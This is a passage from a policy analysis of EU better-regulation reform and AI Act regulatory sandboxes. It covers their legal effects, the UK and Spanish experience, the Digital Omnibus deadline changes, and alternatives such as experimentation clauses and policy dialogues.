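Giving up the analysis of individual laws would be especially risky now that the European Commission is loosening its procedures. In April 2026 it announced a reform of better regulation, promising "simplicity by design" and high-quality impact assessments, with gradual changes to the guidelines and the Toolbox. The reform also lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases, sometimes with less consultation and a lighter assessment.

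The Good Lobby's *The New EU Better Regulation Toolbox* (2026) reports a specialist discussion of the reform. Claudio Radaelli of the European University Institute asked what kind of urgency could justify bypassing evidence. Elizabeth Golberg, a former Commission director, said that repealing a law should take as much discipline as making one. Environmental groups are more hostile. EEB's *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* criticises the reform for not systematically counting the costs of failing to act, such as pollution.

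Renda does not want the innovation principle to weaken protection, but a check that counts only companies' losses will favour weaker rules. Each review must therefore also measure harm, as the exam rule does by counting wrong grades.

When the Commission rushes a law through, Renda and colleagues suggest assessing it soon after it takes effect. This would be better than no assessment, but the law could already have allowed harm by then.

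### An AI assistant for officials

In 2022, Renda suggested turning the Better Regulation Toolbox into an interactive guide because it had grown so long. The 2026 study proposes using a language model to advise officials on methods and help them draft laws and impact assessments. The model would draw its answers from a curated set of documents, which makes invented answers less likely, though it could still get the documents' contents wrong. Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, has tried a similar tool for EU law.

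The study suggests that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board could watch these exchanges and step in when the advice goes wrong. The Board is a poor choice because, by the study's own account, it very often lacks the knowledge to guide officials on the most sophisticated kinds of rule. It would also have to judge assessments it had helped to shape, so a separate team should supervise the assistant.

The assistant might be more useful after a law has taken effect. According to *Harnessing eTools to Simplify and Strengthen EU Regulation*, by the consultancy Ecorys, most existing digital tools help to identify needs and draft laws, and far fewer help to evaluate laws in force. An AI system could compare an impact assessment's predictions with what happened, but it would need the later evaluations, which the Commission often leaves unpublished. Renda and colleagues want all of these evaluations on one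 public website, which would help outside researchers even if the Commission never builds the assistant.

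## Do regulatory sandboxes help with AI?

There is little evidence so far that regulatory sandboxes help with AI. In a sandbox, firms test an innovation for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The best-known one, in the UK, made it easier for financial start-ups to raise money. The AI Act's sandboxes work differently, and in May 2026 Spain was the only EU country with one in operation. Renda wants governments to experiment more when they make rules, but he and his co-authors doubt that the EU's sandboxes are adequate.

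### From application to exit

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU country to set up an AI sandbox or share one with other countries. Companies can choose whether to join. Suppose a small company has built software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and is unsure what the Act requires. It can apply to the national authority that runs the sandbox. The authority must reply within three months and can charge small firms only for exceptional costs. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, the Commission's draft rules of December 2025 allow only systems that are not yet on the market to enter.

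The company and the authority then agree on a plan for what they will test, how, for how long and with what safeguards. They may test the software on old applications or, under extra conditions, on real applicants. The authority explains what the law expects and looks for risks to safety and fundamental rights. If the software unfairly marks down older applicants, the company must correct it, and the authority can stop the tests if no correction works.

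At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities and their results. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. If it shows these documents to inspectors or to an outside body that certifies its product, they must take the documents positively into account and try to speed up their checks. But most providers of high-risk AI check their own systems, so there is often no outside certification to speed up.

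### Advice, not exemption

A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act. If another regulator, such as the data protection authority, helped to supervise the tests and gave guidance, the company is also safe from fines under the law that regulator enforces. This second protection may matter more, because most of the AI Act's duties begin only when a product goes on the market, while data protection law applies to any test that uses personal data.

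The company still has to obey the law. The authority can use the discretion the law already gives it, but it cannot suspend the company's legal duties. The main exception lets companies reuse personal data collected for other purposes, under strict conditions, to develop certain AI systems in the public interest. If a test harms someone, the company must pay for the damage under the ordinary liability rules.

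A good exit report gives a company useful evidence, but it does not create a presumption of conformity the way compliance with an official standard does. An inspector may still conclude that the product breaks the rules.

Sandboxes elsewhere can go further. *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* defines them as temporary regimes that waive or modify rules, or give tailored guidance, for a limited number of participants. An authority needs a legal basis to waive a rule. An experimentation clause can provide one by empowering the authority to permit tests that depart from the ordinary rules.

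In the earlier example, a rule requires teachers to re-mark one in five exam papers graded by software. In a sandbox like the AI Act's, the authority could advise schools on how to organise the re-marking, but they would still have to re-mark one paper in five. Under an experimentation clause, it could let 20 schools re-mark only one paper in 20 for a year and compare their rate of wrong grades with that of other schools. The clause would thus let the authority test the rule itself, as well as products against the rule as in a sandbox. The trial would expose some pupils to more wrong grades, so the authority would have to limit it and correct the errors it finds.

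### Renda's doubts

Renda and colleagues want experiments to become a normal part of rulemaking. In their 2026 study of the innovation principle, they criticise the Commission's guidance for not explaining when an experiment is better than a detailed rule. They see the growing use of sandboxes in EU law as progress, but call the implementation of sandboxes at EU level "rather embryonic". They find the few early cases, such as Spain's, "not very reassuring" about the value of sandboxes for testing whether a system conforms to the AI Act.

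Their explanation is that sandboxes tend to work only if the authority in charge is highly reputed, well resourced and highly competent. This is plausible because an authority without specialists may miss a fault in the hiring software, and investors and foreign inspectors will give little weight to an exit report from an authority they do not trust.

However, the study offers little evidence for its verdict on Spain. It gives no figures and does not explain what went wrong. For the state of EU sandboxes, it cites a paper by Renda, Mifsud and Haegeman that it listed as forthcoming in April 2026 and that does not appear to have come out yet.

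Others share these doubts. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board has repeatedly asked whether sandboxes lower barriers for innovators or just add another layer of governance. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin cites a World Bank report on finance. The World Bank found real benefits but warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh them.

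Financial regulators in Europe can choose whether to open a sandbox, and only 11 of 30 countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area run one, according to *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026). The AI Act removes this choice, so even a country whose authority has few AI specialists must take part. If Renda is right about what makes sandboxes work, small countries would do better to share one.

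### What the UK study found

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, studied whether the sandbox helped young financial technology companies raise money. Companies entered in groups at different times, so the researchers could compare those already in the sandbox with those that entered later. They also compared participants with similar companies that never entered.

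After entering the sandbox, companies raised about 15% more capital than the comparison firms, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The researchers think this happened because the sandbox gave investors better information about the companies and reduced regulatory costs or uncertainty.

The comparison with later entrants is good because the regulator had selected those companies too. It does not completely rule out that companies applied when they were about to grow anyway. Applying the result to AI is a bigger problem.

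Many financial companies cannot operate without a licence from the Financial Conduct Authority. In its sandbox, they could get a restricted licence for the test, and the authority could sometimes waive or modify its own rules. Investors therefore learned that the regulator that controlled market entry had examined the company. Most AI companies need no licence, and an AI Act exit report does not let them sell anything they could not sell before.

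The study also measured success in money raised, which is only one aim of an AI sandbox. The AI Act's sandboxes are also supposed to find risks to safety and fundamental rights, and a company can attract investors without a safe product. According to The Regulatory Review, critics of the UK scheme say it gave companies an appearance of regulatory approval without dealing properly with risks to the wider financial system.

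Some harms from AI are also hard to detect in a small test. Suppose the hiring software shortlists 30% of younger applicants and 24% of equally qualified older ones. A test with 100 applicants from each group would miss this difference more than four times in five, by the usual statistical standard. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need roughly 850 from each group. It could use old applications to reach that number, but those would not show how recruiters react to the software's rankings.

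### Spain and the other 26

Spain's AI sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. That December, AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, published guidelines, based on this experience, on complying with the AI Act.

The sandbox had twelve systems and no comparison group, so its results cannot show whether it made products safer or brought them to market sooner. It could hardly have tested conformity fully either, because the European standards for high-risk AI were not ready. The lack of standards would have hampered even a very competent authority, and it may explain part of Renda's disappointment.

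The guidelines are the sandbox's most useful known result, since companies that never took part can use them too. They came out while official EU guidance on high-risk AI was still pending, though other countries' authorities do not have to follow AESIA's advice. Renda and his co-authors think the Act lacked guidance based on practical cases, but they do not weigh the benefit of these guidelines when they judge the Spanish sandbox.

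Spain has had more success with its financial sandbox, created by a 2020 law. It has run several rounds, and the central bank publishes how many projects applied and how many reached testing. Renda and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund report that found the authorities had learned a significant amount. The sandbox's success fits the researchers' view that the authority running a sandbox matters, because the financial sandbox relies on long-established supervisors, while AESIA is new. The difference also fits a simpler explanation, that the AI sandbox has had less time.

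Most other countries are far behind. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern: one sandbox was running, five countries were building one, four had said they intended to and 16 had announced no plans. These figures add up to 26, so one country is missing. In May 2026, still only one sandbox was running.

### What the Omnibus changed

National sandboxes were originally due by 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that also postponed the high-risk duties, moved this deadline to 2 August 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the new deadline, a company that joins that day will have only four months to test and correct its hiring software before the high-risk duties begin in December. Makers of AI in products such as lifts and toys will have a year.

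The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level. The Commission had proposed it for 2028, as CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) noted, but the final article gives no starting date.

The EU sandbox would be open only to systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same company or corporate group, and systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. Several sensitive uses are excluded, such as critical infrastructure and the courts. Small and medium-sized companies, and those that have just outgrown that category, get priority.

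This priority may help few small companies, because few develop their own general-purpose models. A start-up that builds hiring software on another company's model does not meet the main condition, so it would normally have to use a national sandbox.

Under the Omnibus, a company that wants to test its system in real conditions inside a sandbox can now put all the paperwork into one plan. The Omnibus also lets more companies run such tests outside a sandbox, including makers of high-risk AI for products such as medical devices. Countries may allow these tests for cars and aircraft too. This makes testing easier but also gives companies one less reason to join a sandbox.

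### Why join, and where?

Critics think companies have little to gain from joining a sandbox. Participants remain liable for damage, get no exemption and leave without a presumption of conformity. Small firms may also lack the lawyers and staff to apply and deal with supervisors, even though access is free.

The main reply is that good advice is expensive. A sandbox that spares a company 40 hours of legal advice saves it €10,000 to €64,000 at the legal fees in Renda's 2021 cost study. An employee who spends half of each week on the sandbox for six months costs about €17,000 at the study's hourly wage. A company could therefore save or lose money by joining, depending on how much useful guidance the authority gives. This again supports Renda's emphasis on competent authorities.

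Making companies liable for damage may put some of them off, but exempting them would be worse. If the hiring software wrongly rejects someone during a test, that person should not bear the loss because the company was experimenting. Instead of exempting companies, authorities could require insurance or limit the number of people affected.

Another criticism is that sandboxes could lead to inconsistent enforcement of the Act. Marcelin warns that some national authorities will have more resources than others, and that companies could pick a less strict sandbox. A company that followed lax advice in good faith would be protected from a fine but would still have to correct its product.

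The Omnibus tries to prevent this with common rules. The Commission must specify how authorities set up, run and supervise sandboxes, and now also how they are governed, including how authorities cooperate and how data protection regulators take part. These rules can make application forms and exit reports more alike, but they cannot give every authority the same number of specialists. The exit report's limited legal effect is a better safeguard, because an inspector in another country can still challenge a product that a lenient authority assessed favourably.

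The two criticisms call for opposite remedies. If legislators gave the exit report more legal force, more companies would join, but they would also have more reason to look for a lenient authority. Adding a presumption of conformity before authorities apply similar standards would therefore be risky. Until then, authorities can attract companies by giving quick, useful answers.

### Other ways to experiment

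Renda and colleagues suggest several alternatives to sandboxes. Some countries, which they do not name, have replaced sandboxes with policy dialogues, less structured discussions in which regulators explain to companies how they interpret the rules. The study also mentions testbeds, where companies can test a product with suitable equipment and technical help, and Portugal's "technological free zones", which allow real-world tests in many sectors.

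The innovation deals that the Commission abandoned could return in a different form. Companies and others would propose a change to an existing rule, and regulators could test the change for a limited period where the law allows. Changing the law would still require the normal legislative process. The authors insist on proper scrutiny of such proposals, which is essential because established companies could use them to get rules that favour them.

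| Method | What the company gets | Could it relax a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act sandbox | Supervised tests, guidance and an exit report | No, apart from some reuse of personal data |
| Experimentation clause | Permission for a limited trial | Yes, within the limits of the clause |
| Policy dialogue | An explanation of how regulators read the rules | No |
| Testbed | Equipment and technical help | Not by itself |
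| Redesigned innovation deal | A chance to propose and try a change | Yes, where the law leaves room |

A policy dialogue is probably enough for a company that only wants to know whether its product counts as high-risk, and a dialogue needs far fewer staff than a sandbox. Hiring software that may discriminate has to be tested, so a dialogue is not enough. Dialogues and testbeds are cheaper to try than a sandbox, but the study has no figures on how well they work, so they are not proven replacements.

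The study's clearest example of an experiment that shaped a law comes from disability policy rather than AI. In 2016 the Commission launched a trial of a common disability card, which eight countries joined voluntarily. The card gave holders discounts and other benefits when they travelled to other participating countries, but its effect varied because businesses did not have to accept it. After evaluating the trial, the Commission proposed a law to introduce the card across the EU, and legislators adopted the law in 2024.

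With AI, legislators fixed the duties first, and most sandboxes will open three years later. The authorities must report to the AI Office every year on good practice, incidents and lessons learned. These reports could still help improve the rules, but only if they cover failed tests as well as successful ones. If more qualified companies apply than a sandbox can take, the authority could also choose among them by lot and later compare the products of those admitted with the products of those turned away.
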